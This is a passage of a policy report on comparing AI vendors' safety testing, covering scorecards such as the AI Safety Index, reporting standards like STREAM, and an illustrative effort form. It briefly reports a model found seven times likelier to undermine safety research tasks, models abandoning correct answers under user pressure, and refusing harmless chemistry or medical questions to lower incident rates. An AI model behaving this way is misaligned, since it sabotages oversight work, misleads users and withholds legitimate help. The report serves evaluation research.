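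The Safety Index has a similar weakness at an earlier stage, the choice of which risks to cover. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and with support from more than 20 other organisations, including Gray Swan and Scale AI. The first version of the index concentrates on the harms that these partners identified as most concerning. Companies that sell models therefore helped to decide what a safety score should cover, as antivirus vendors did through AMTSO.

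Some critics doubt that written rules can make testers independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, wrote for its members. He argues that the standard's employment check misses testers who recently worked or consulted for the vendor, or who have a job offer pending. He also argues that the standard can't address a tester's fear of losing access to future models after an unfavourable report.

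That fear should matter less for common tests than for tests before release. FAR.AI needed only the access that any customer can buy, so it did not depend on a vendor's invitation. The most revealing tests need access that also gives the vendor the most power over the tester. UK AISI's deeper tests depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a vendor can leave the institute out, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

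## Do public scorecards improve safety practice?

Scorecards grade AI companies on practices such as letting outsiders test a model before release, rather than comparing their products on a common test. Their publishers hope that a poor grade, visible to customers and regulators, will push a company to do better. AI scorecards are a few years old, so the best evidence on whether this works comes from New York, which began publishing death rates for heart surgery in 1990.

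### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the best-known scorecards for AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies returned.

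Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using the American letter scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
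| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

The risk-assessment domain comes closest to measuring safety testing. One of its six indicators is whether a company tested its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Institute staff take the evidence mainly from system cards. They listed five kinds of biological and chemical test for Claude Opus 4.7, including red teaming by nine biologists and two chemists, but found nothing to list for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

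Another indicator covers testing by outsiders before release. The survey asks which independent organisations tested the company's best model, what ties they had to the company, and whether they could publish their findings. It also asks for the deepest access any tester had, from the public interface to the model's internal calculations, and the longest period of continuous access, in bands from under a week to over five weeks. A company scores well if the tests cover many risks and the testers have deep access and real independence.

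### Whether effort affects the grade

The survey has no questions about hours, numbers of testers or spending, and the grading guidance doesn't cover them either. An A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and a C means partial tests of uneven quality with little outside input. Reviewers can see a few amounts in the evidence, such as the 11 experts who tested Opus 4.7, but no rule converts these into points. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

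The grades do not seem to have depended on how long outside access lasted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their longest period of outside access was two to three weeks, and the evidence includes no figure for Anthropic, yet all three received a C+ for risk assessment.

A vendor gains little in the Future of Life Institute's index by generating another hundred thousand test prompts. But readers can't use the grades to tell which of the three leading companies tested hardest, and the institute can't verify what companies report. According to the institute's winter 2025 edition, xAI reported giving outside testers more than five weeks of access, the longest period any company gave, but didn't name any of them.

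Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the survey. The other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still lose marks on both.

### What changed between editions

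The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition, which makes the two sets of grades easier to compare. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Meta's rise reflects a change in what it published. The Future of Life Institute noted in winter that Meta had mentioned testing whether Llama 4 could help with weapons but disclosed no details of its methods. For its next flagship, Muse Spark, Meta published a long safety report and named outside testers, including Apollo Research and Irregular.

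There is no evidence that Meta did this because of its D grade. Reviewers linked its change in attitude to a leadership reshuffle. California had also begun requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. All of this happened at around the same time, and because every major vendor was being graded, there is no ungraded group to compare Meta with.

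xAI's fall is partly a result of silence. It did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, so the five weeks of outside access that it had reported in winter dropped out of the evidence. It may have tested its newer model just as much. Reviewers also gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of people, including minors. The institute had just added an indicator for serious incidents to that domain, so new criteria may account for some of the fall.

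OpenAI's drop from C+ to C means very little. Its score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, and changing one domain's grade by a single step, such as from C to C+, changes the overall score by about 0.05. The index also lists OpenAI's grade as C+ in some places and C in others.

Meanwhile, the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Reviewers criticised these changes, but repeated grading had not prevented them. Some companies said that whether they paused would now depend on what competitors did, which suggests that competition influenced them more than the index did.

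### Mistral's objection

The French company Mistral came last the first time the index included it. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports Mistral's objection that the index was designed for closed models. Mistral releases many open-weight models. It argued that the index penalises them because customers decide how to adjust and deploy them, and can build the safety controls their situation requires.

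In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he was very disappointed by Mistral's result because Europe had been a leader in AI safety. He added that the institute had contacted Mistral many times, but the company had not answered its survey. The missing survey response explains why reviewers had so little evidence, but Tegmark's reply doesn't address the argument about open models.

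Mistral is right about some indicators. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once they have downloaded the model. But a company can test any model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and has more reason to do so if it can't recall the model afterwards. Three Chinese companies that also release open-weight models scored higher than Mistral, although one of them, DeepSeek, was only 0.14 points ahead.

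Customers may also need more from the original developer than Mistral suggests. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, quoted by Whitehead, said that companies that host an open-weight model themselves want to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

The low grade does not seem to have changed Mistral's position. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that the company would not slow down.

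### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, offers better evidence that a scorecard can change what companies do, or at least what they publish. It scores developers out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose, on subjects from training data to how people use the model.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For this second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on their own models, and each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The index clearly caused some of that disclosure, because the companies published the information in response to the researchers' request.

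The gain did not last. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported an average of 40. However, they had scored a different group of companies and changed the list of indicators. Nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
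| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| Average of the nine | 55 | 49 |

These nine companies' scores fell by only about six points on average. The other two-thirds of the drop comes from changes in which companies the index covered. The five developers that left had averaged 63 in 2024, while the four that joined, including xAI and DeepSeek, averaged about 22 in 2025.

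The new indicators may explain some or all of the remaining six points. They cover how companies acquire data and how they monitor people's use of the models, as well as the use itself, and developers tend to disclose little about any of these. Separating the effect of stricter criteria from that of greater secrecy would require rescoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 list. Still, IBM and Writer both improved, so the new list can't be impossibly strict. Meta's 29-point fall is also consistent with the thin documentation for Llama 4 that the Future of Life Institute noted.

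### Simula's comparison of system cards

A scorecard based on system cards can only be as good as those cards. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not grade the companies.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best results because they depended on internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into its training data.

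The Simula researchers' sharpest criticism is about emphasis. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in its card, but the researchers thought a reassuring headline had obscured it. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A scorecard that awards a point for disclosure would give both companies full credit, even if most readers never noticed the bad news.

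The researchers also objected to a safeguard that weakened the model on some advanced tasks without telling users, but Anthropic had already changed it. An Anthropic changelog dated 11 June records a revised description of the safeguard, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the safeguard now switches users to an Opus model. Simula published its analysis after the US government's order of 12 June took the models offline, so the analysis can't have prompted the change.

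### New York's heart surgeons

Health researchers can test the effect of scorecards more rigorously, because some American states published death rates while most did not. In 1989, New York's health department began collecting data on every coronary bypass operation, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. The department began publishing hospitals' death rates in 1990 and soon added individual surgeons' rates after a newspaper sued.

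The early results looked excellent. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45% over the same period.

Some hospitals used the figures to find and fix problems. St Peter's Hospital in Albany discovered that its high death rate came mostly from emergency patients, about a quarter of whom died in 1992. Its doctors began stabilising these patients before operating, and none died the following year. Several surgeons who rarely did the operation and had poor results also stopped doing it.

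Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among older patients in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. This suggests that New York's publication of death rates helped, but Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) found a similar improvement in Massachusetts, which published no such figures.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for harm as well as benefit. They compared older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published death rates, with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending in the year before treatment. After publication began, bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients relative to other states, which suggests that hospitals and surgeons were avoiding sicker people.

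Dranove and colleagues also followed all older people admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A hospital can't make this group healthier by refusing to operate. Sicker patients in the group had worse outcomes after publication, including more heart failure, and their care cost more. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

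These findings can all be true. The death rate among surgery patients could fall partly because care improved and partly because surgeons turned away people who needed surgery, which can lower the rate because it excludes anyone refused an operation.

### Risk adjustment and its limits

New York tried to prevent this with risk adjustment. Its statisticians used each patient's age and illnesses to predict the chance of death, added up the predictions to get each hospital's expected deaths, and then calculated

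adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

Suppose the state average is 3% and two hospitals each operate on 1,000 people. The first takes very ill patients and has 40 deaths where the model predicts 50, so its adjusted rate is 2.4%. The second takes healthier patients and has only 20 deaths, but the model predicts 16, so its adjusted rate is higher, at 3.75%.

Risk adjustment accounts only for illnesses that the hospital records. A surgeon may see that a patient is frail in ways the form doesn't cover. If the model estimates that patient's risk at 5% but the surgeon estimates it at 10%, operating will probably worsen the surgeon's adjusted rate, so the surgeon still has a reason to refuse.

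Hospitals can also improve their adjusted death rates by recording more of their patients' illnesses. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years. They attributed roughly two-fifths of the fall in the adjusted death rate to changes in recording. The new entries lowered the adjusted rate without preventing any deaths, though some may have been honest corrections of careless records.

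Adjustment doesn't remove luck either. A surgeon who does 100 operations, each with a 3% risk of death, has about a 5% chance of no deaths and an 8% chance of six or more.

### How AI vendors could game their figures

An AI vendor has more control over its figures than a surgeon does, because it often chooses the tests, the testers and the definition of failure. Scorecards also have no equivalent of New York's patient data to predict how often a product should fail under a given set of attacks, so they don't adjust the figures of a vendor that invites the toughest testers.

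The simplest way for a vendor to inflate its published test count is to add near-copies of existing tests. But there is no public evidence that any vendor has added worthless tests to raise its total.

Choosing easy tests has clearer effects. Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (August 2026) describes a test of 21 models in which a simulated user kept pressing for a bad answer. The models often answered correctly at first and then gave in. A vendor that tested only the first answer would report a much better result, perhaps without intending to mislead.

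A vendor looks safer when its model fails tests of dangerous abilities, so it could make failure more likely by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index criticised xAI for making too little effort to bring out its model's abilities, but nobody has shown that xAI did this to get a reassuring result.

Some tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, because the best models now pass them all. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those models, points out that the company must then use its own judgement to decide whether a model is too dangerous. The reviewer was content to trust Anthropic and OpenAI with this so far, but would not trust most of their competitors.

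Vendors have also tested less thoroughly for certain dangers, though apparently not because of scorecards. In a human uplift trial, researchers measure whether people with access to a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and reviewers found that no company had run one for the flagship model they were grading. The AI Safety Index gives credit for these trials, so a company trying to improve its grade would run more of them, and cost and time are likelier explanations for the decline.

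The closest parallel to surgeons turning away sick patients would be a vendor keeping out the testers most likely to find problems. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but there is no evidence that it wanted to avoid a bad result. A vendor could also lower its incident rate by making its product refuse harmless questions about chemistry or medicine. People who needed those answers would then go without, much like the patients whom surgeons declined to treat.

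New York's health department guarded against false records by checking samples of hospitals' data against patients' medical files. The Future of Life Institute has no such access to AI companies' test records, so it has to assume their official reports are true.

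## What should a comparable testing report contain?

A scorecard can grade companies only on what they publish, and each company publishes something different. Researchers and governments have therefore drawn up standards for what a report on an AI test should contain. Most of these standards focus on test scores, so they only partly cover testing effort.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

The most detailed standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

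| Group | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what score would be worrying, and an example question |
| Test design and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the model's best performance |
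| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or some other point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report gets 1 point for including the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for the minimum alone, and 0 for less. For example, the minimum for safeguards is to state which ones were active and whether testers tried to get past them. For full credit, the report must also describe how rigorous those attempts were. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, a red team spends six weeks and 240 person-hours developing ways past the safeguards, then 12 more person-hours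 on one test that the model often refused to answer.

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when a model does. Another three apply only if human experts took the test for comparison, and two only if they did not.

A STREAM score measures how well a company described its tests, so an honest account of a bad test can get full marks. The score counts only information in the system card itself, so a company gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the paper that introduced the test.

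### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard in October 2025 to three system cards from the previous spring. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each card met at least partly:

| System card | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
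| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The companies could improve a lot by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those, at least one card met it fully. No card met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how testers got the model to perform at its best, or a concrete statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

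These gaps can change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developer ran the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

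Google's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model did.

All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies against their own idea of a good report. They settled disagreements by discussion or a vote and let each company comment on a draft. They also chose cards that were more detailed than most, so the average company's card was probably worse. Nobody seems to have published a later scoring with STREAM, so these results are weak evidence about the much longer system cards of 2026.

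### What public test results leave out

A checklist depends on someone reading each report. Another approach is to put results into one format that a computer can search. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, created such a format and a public database that uses it. Each record has up to five parts:

- who produced the result, and whether they developed the model
- which model they tested and how they reached it
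- the settings they used
- the scores and what they mean
- the individual questions and answers, if available

A testing report should include the test settings because the same model can get very different scores on the same test. Two groups reported 63.7 and 48.8 for the same Llama model on a well-known knowledge test because they ran it with different software. The database keeps both results, along with whatever each group disclosed about its method.

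It also accepts incomplete records, so Batzner and colleagues could measure what people leave out. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 reporting formats. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of records included the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Only 30% included the number of samples behind an estimate of uncertainty.

*Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, combines this database with descriptions of the tests themselves. Its creators reviewed 52 papers on good practice and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, then built a tool that flags four things about a published score: whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it agrees with other reports. The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal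 for short summaries of evaluations.

Running the tool on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks showed how little most reports contain:

| What the survey checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Typical (median) share of documentation fields filled in for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
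| Basic settings disclosed when both the developer and an outsider reported a result | 0.0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differed by more than the 5% threshold | 94 of 181 |

In one case, different sources reported scores from about 12 to 76 for the same model on a test called MMLU-Pro. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, none of the results included the evaluation plan or the limits the testers set.

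Most of these results measure general ability rather than safety, and a missing temperature setting doesn't mean the testing was careless. But the survey shows that voluntary reporting leaves even simple fields blank, including settings that a developer knows and could publish in one line.

*Evaluation Cards* shows which items a company has left blank but doesn't grade companies on them. This makes it easier for companies to take part, but gives those with many blanks little reason to fill them in.

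### Canada's advice to evaluators

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance is shorter and applies to any kind of evaluation. It appears in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department. At a minimum, evaluators should report:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- the exact model or system, with its settings
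- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

A report should state the uncertainty in its results, and ISED gives an example of why. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% range of 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, the ranges overlap, and the difference may be luck.

The guidance also distinguishes tests that make a request once from tests that phrase the same request hundreds of ways. Both can be valid, but they represent different users. If the vendor doesn't report which kind it ran, a reader could mistake a test of ordinary use for a test of resistance to attack.

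### Results with and without safeguards

A good safety score can mean that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or that it has them and its safeguards keep people from using them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models both with and without safeguards and publish both results. Testing with safeguards shows how hard they are to get past, and testing without them shows how much harm someone could do after getting past them.

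Researchers at FAR.AI tried this on four leading models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough not to be blocked. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
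| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous when judged only on knowledge. Refusals alone make o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker a more knowledgeable assistant. Bowen and colleagues set the thresholds between safe and risky at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and described them as arbitrary.

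When they wrote, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with refusals reduced and with safeguards on. Anthropic had published only results with refusals reduced, and Google had published only results with safeguards on. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 later gave both kinds of result for one jailbreak.

Safeguards can also block harmless requests, so *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends publishing how often this happens, along with how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass.

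### Which effort figures the standards cover

All of these standards would make results easier to compare, but they cover effort unevenly:

| Effort figure | Coverage in the standards |
|---|---|
| Number of distinct test questions | STREAM requires it; Every Eval Ever has an optional field |
| Number of repeated runs | STREAM, for full credit |
| Time spent trying to get past safeguards | STREAM, for full credit, as one way to show rigour |
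| Computing | STREAM, as a limit on each test; *Evaluation Cards*, as the amount used |
| Money | *Evaluation Cards* |
| Time to consider results before release | STREAM requires it |
| Number and skill of attackers | No field in STREAM or Every Eval Ever |
| When and why testing stopped | *Evaluation Cards* checks only for limits on agent tests |
| Failures found and fixed | No field in STREAM or Every Eval Ever |
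| Time to the first serious failure | No field in STREAM or Every Eval Ever |

The Canadian guidance doesn't mention hours, staff or budgets. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation costs are underreported and hard to work out from their data, and want later versions of the format to make these costs clearer.

The biggest omission from STREAM, the industry's most detailed reporting standard, is red teaming. The standard covers fixed sets of questions, and McCaslin and colleagues consider red teaming different enough to need further rules. STREAM therefore doesn't cover the industry's best-known effort figures, OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours and Anthropic's 1,000 bounty hours, which both came from red teaming.

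### A short form for testing effort

The form below is an illustration. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, but each field is based on a published standard or a problem that researchers have documented. A vendor would fill in a separate form for each risk area in each version of its product.

| Field | What the vendor states | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact version, which safeguards and tools were on, and any differences from the released product | McCaslin and colleagues; Bowen and colleagues |
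| Risk area | The harm that testers looked for, and the kind of user or attacker they represented | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Access | Ordinary, partial or full access, with dates | Charnock and colleagues' three levels |
| Testers and their skill | How many, their qualifications, any ties to the vendor, and how many planted flaws they found | STREAM's rules for graders, extended to attackers; ISED on conflicts of interest; Kaur on positive controls |
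| Hours or computing, by method | Person-hours for people and GPU hours for programs, never added together | STREAM's sample answers; *Evaluation Cards* |
| Distinct tests | The number left after removing near-copies, and the rule for removing them | STREAM's count of unique questions; Golchin and Wetter on duplicates |
| Stopping rule | What ended the testing, and whether the vendor decided this beforehand | Tava's account of stopping partly for lack of money |
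| Failures found and fixed | The number at each level of severity, and how many fixes testers checked | Majumdar and colleagues on tracking findings |
| Time to the first serious failure | Person-hours or computing before it appeared, repeated after fixes | *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, on how easily people can get past safeguards |

The first line of the report has to state what was tested. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project to make biological evaluations comparable across organisations, distinguishes tests of a model, of a configured system, of a set of safeguards, and of how AI access changes what people can do. Each supports a different conclusion, so a vendor can't report hours spent testing the model as testing of the finished product.

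Some outside testers already publish part of this information. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reported that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with biological content filtering disabled. SecureBio covers the version, safeguards and dates in three sentences, but the dates alone don't show how many people worked during those eight days.

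Vendors need a shared rule for counting distinct tests. Golchin and Wetter's work on AdvBench showed that the share of requests that count as unique depends heavily on how similarity is defined, so two vendors with different definitions could report very different totals for the same prompts.

A test with planted flaws provides some evidence for the skill field. The vendor prepares copies of its product with known weaknesses and gives them to the testers without revealing where the weaknesses are. A team that finds nine out of ten will probably find similar weaknesses in the real product, whatever its members' qualifications. The flaws must resemble real ones, and someone outside the company should choose them because a vendor could cheat by planting easy ones.

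The time to the first serious failure is the most direct measure of how hard a product is to break. The vendor has to define "serious" before testing begins and measure the time in person-hours, not elapsed time. If testers find no serious failure, the vendor should report the total search time as a minimum, such as "more than 800 person-hours".

A long time to first failure can also mean that the testers were unskilled. No single field is suitable for ranking vendors, for the same reason that miles between disengagements were unsuitable for ranking self-driving cars.

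OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 contains part of what a comparable report needs. It gives the model, the risk area, the level of access, the GPU hours of the automated search, and a rough time to failure (UK AISI often found universal jailbreaks within hours). But it omits the number of human testers, the hours they worked, and the number of problems that the private organisations found.

### Two vendors on the same form

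Eastvale and Westholme are invented companies, and all their figures are illustrative. Each sells a coding assistant and has tested whether the assistant will help with cyberattacks.

| Field | Eastvale | Westholme |
|---|---|---|
| System version | An earlier model, without the product's filters or tools | The release version, with its filters and tools, and again with the filters off |
| Risk area | Help with cyberattacks by amateurs | Help with cyberattacks by amateurs and professionals |
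| Access | Ordinary user access | Partial access, with the filters' decisions visible |
| Testers and their skill | 250 crowdworkers with no security background; found 2 of 10 planted flaws | 10 security specialists; found 9 of 10 planted flaws |
| Hours or computing | 4,000 person-hours; 20,000 GPU hours | 800 person-hours; 2,000 GPU hours |
| Distinct tests | 600, from 1 million prompts | 4,500, from 30,000 prompts |
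| Stopping rule | Stopped at the launch date | Stopped after 100 person-hours without a new kind of failure, as planned |
| Failures found and fixed | 6 found, 2 fixed; no fixes checked | 40 found, 37 fixed; all fixes checked |
| Time to the first serious failure | None in 4,000 person-hours | 30 person-hours; after fixes, none in the last 100 |

Eastvale would look better in a press release. It spent five times as many person-hours as Westholme and ten times as many GPU hours, sent 33 times as many prompts, and found no serious failure. Westholme would have to report that its testers found a serious failure after 30 person-hours.

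The rest of the form reverses that impression. Excluding near-copies, Westholme ran more than seven times as many tests as Eastvale. It also tested the product that customers will use, whereas Eastvale tested an older model with different defences. Westholme's early failure gave its engineers something to fix, and its specialists then searched for a further 100 person-hours without finding another failure.

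The planted flaws show how little Eastvale's clean result proves. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a product has one more serious flaw, about as hard to find as the planted ones. Eastvale's testers would miss such a flaw about 80% of the time, so their failure to find it lowers the probability only from 50% to about 44%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

Westholme's testers would miss it about 10% of the time. Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 lowers the probability to about 9%.

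Ten planted flaws make a small sample. The 95% range for the share of flaws each team would find is about 6% to 51% for Eastvale and 60% to 98% for Westholme. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference probably isn't due to luck, but the 44% and 9% figures are rough.

Eastvale's product is the less well tested of the two, but it may still be safer. A buyer would need results from a common test, or incident rates after release, to find out which is safer. The form helps the buyer ask Eastvale better questions, starting with why it tested an old model and left four known failures unfixed.

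### The cost of reporting

Companies write system cards in a hurry, often with several teams and outside testers working to a launch date. Adding fields to the report gives them more work when time is already short. *Evaluation Cards* warns that forms filled in by hand duplicate effort and that people have rarely adopted them.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden of reporting by asking only for details that a company running a rigorous test would already have. They drafted sample answers, found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and provided a three-page template. Every Eval Ever automates some of the work with programs that convert the output of three common testing tools into its format.

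Sharing results can also save money. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, reproducing the database's results could cost up to $370,000, even without the more expensive tests of AI agents. But most of the savings would go to people who reuse the results, while the company that fills in the form would bear the cost.

Some fields in the effort form would take more work than writing a few sentences. Planting flaws takes engineering time, and nobody logs the hours volunteers spend on a public bounty, so Anthropic had to estimate them. A vendor could label such figures as estimates.

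ISED also advises matching disclosure to the system's risk and likely impact. A small company with a recipe helper might therefore fill in only the version, the risk area, the number of distinct tests and the failures, while a company releasing one of the most capable models would fill in everything.

### Trade secrets

A company may not want rivals to know how it tests. This concern is strongest for the methods that bring out a model's best performance, because they can be commercially valuable. That may be one reason no card in Reed and colleagues' comparison fully described these methods.

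STREAM suggests that a company leaving sensitive information out of its report give the full details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, which then states publicly whether the work followed good practice. A company that does this loses no marks for the omission. Readers then have to trust the outside organisation, and its statement is more useful if it lists what it checked.

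The objection is weaker for effort figures, because a rival learns little about a method from knowing that ten specialists spent 800 hours on it. Exact figures for spending or computing might reveal a company's budget, but the company could report a range instead, as companies already do for the length of outside access in the AI Safety Index's survey.

Outside testers can publish some of these details themselves. For example, SecureBio releases its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

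### Help to attackers

A detailed report on a successful jailbreak can help people repeat it, so ISED recommends different levels of detail for three audiences. Developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities. Trusted bodies such as governments can receive sensitive material under controls. The public should get enough to understand and judge the results, without prompts or methods that would help someone misuse the model.

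The effort form has no fields for prompts or methods, so most of it could be public. Two fields need more care. A short time to the first serious failure shows attackers which product is easiest to break, and a list of unfixed failures shows them that it is still worth trying. A vendor could give these figures to a regulator or trusted tester immediately and publish them after fixing the problems. It would also need a publication deadline, because otherwise it could keep an embarrassing figure private by never finishing the repair.

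Publishing test questions lets companies train on them and may reveal dangerous information, so McCaslin and colleagues accept a single example with the sensitive parts removed. A reader can still see how hard the question is, and one question does little damage if it ends up in training data.

Companies can also use safety as an excuse for saying little. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that companies' methods and results were often very opaque, and doubted that fear of spreading dangerous information fully explained this. That fear can't explain why a company leaves out the number of testers or its reason for ending the tests, since neither would help anyone build a weapon.

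## How can testing be compared between deployments of the same model?

A vendor's tests cover only part of what can go wrong in a product built on its model. The company building the product chooses its own instructions, tools and filters, and the vendor can't test products that don't exist yet. Some companies also train the model further, which can weaken its refusals.

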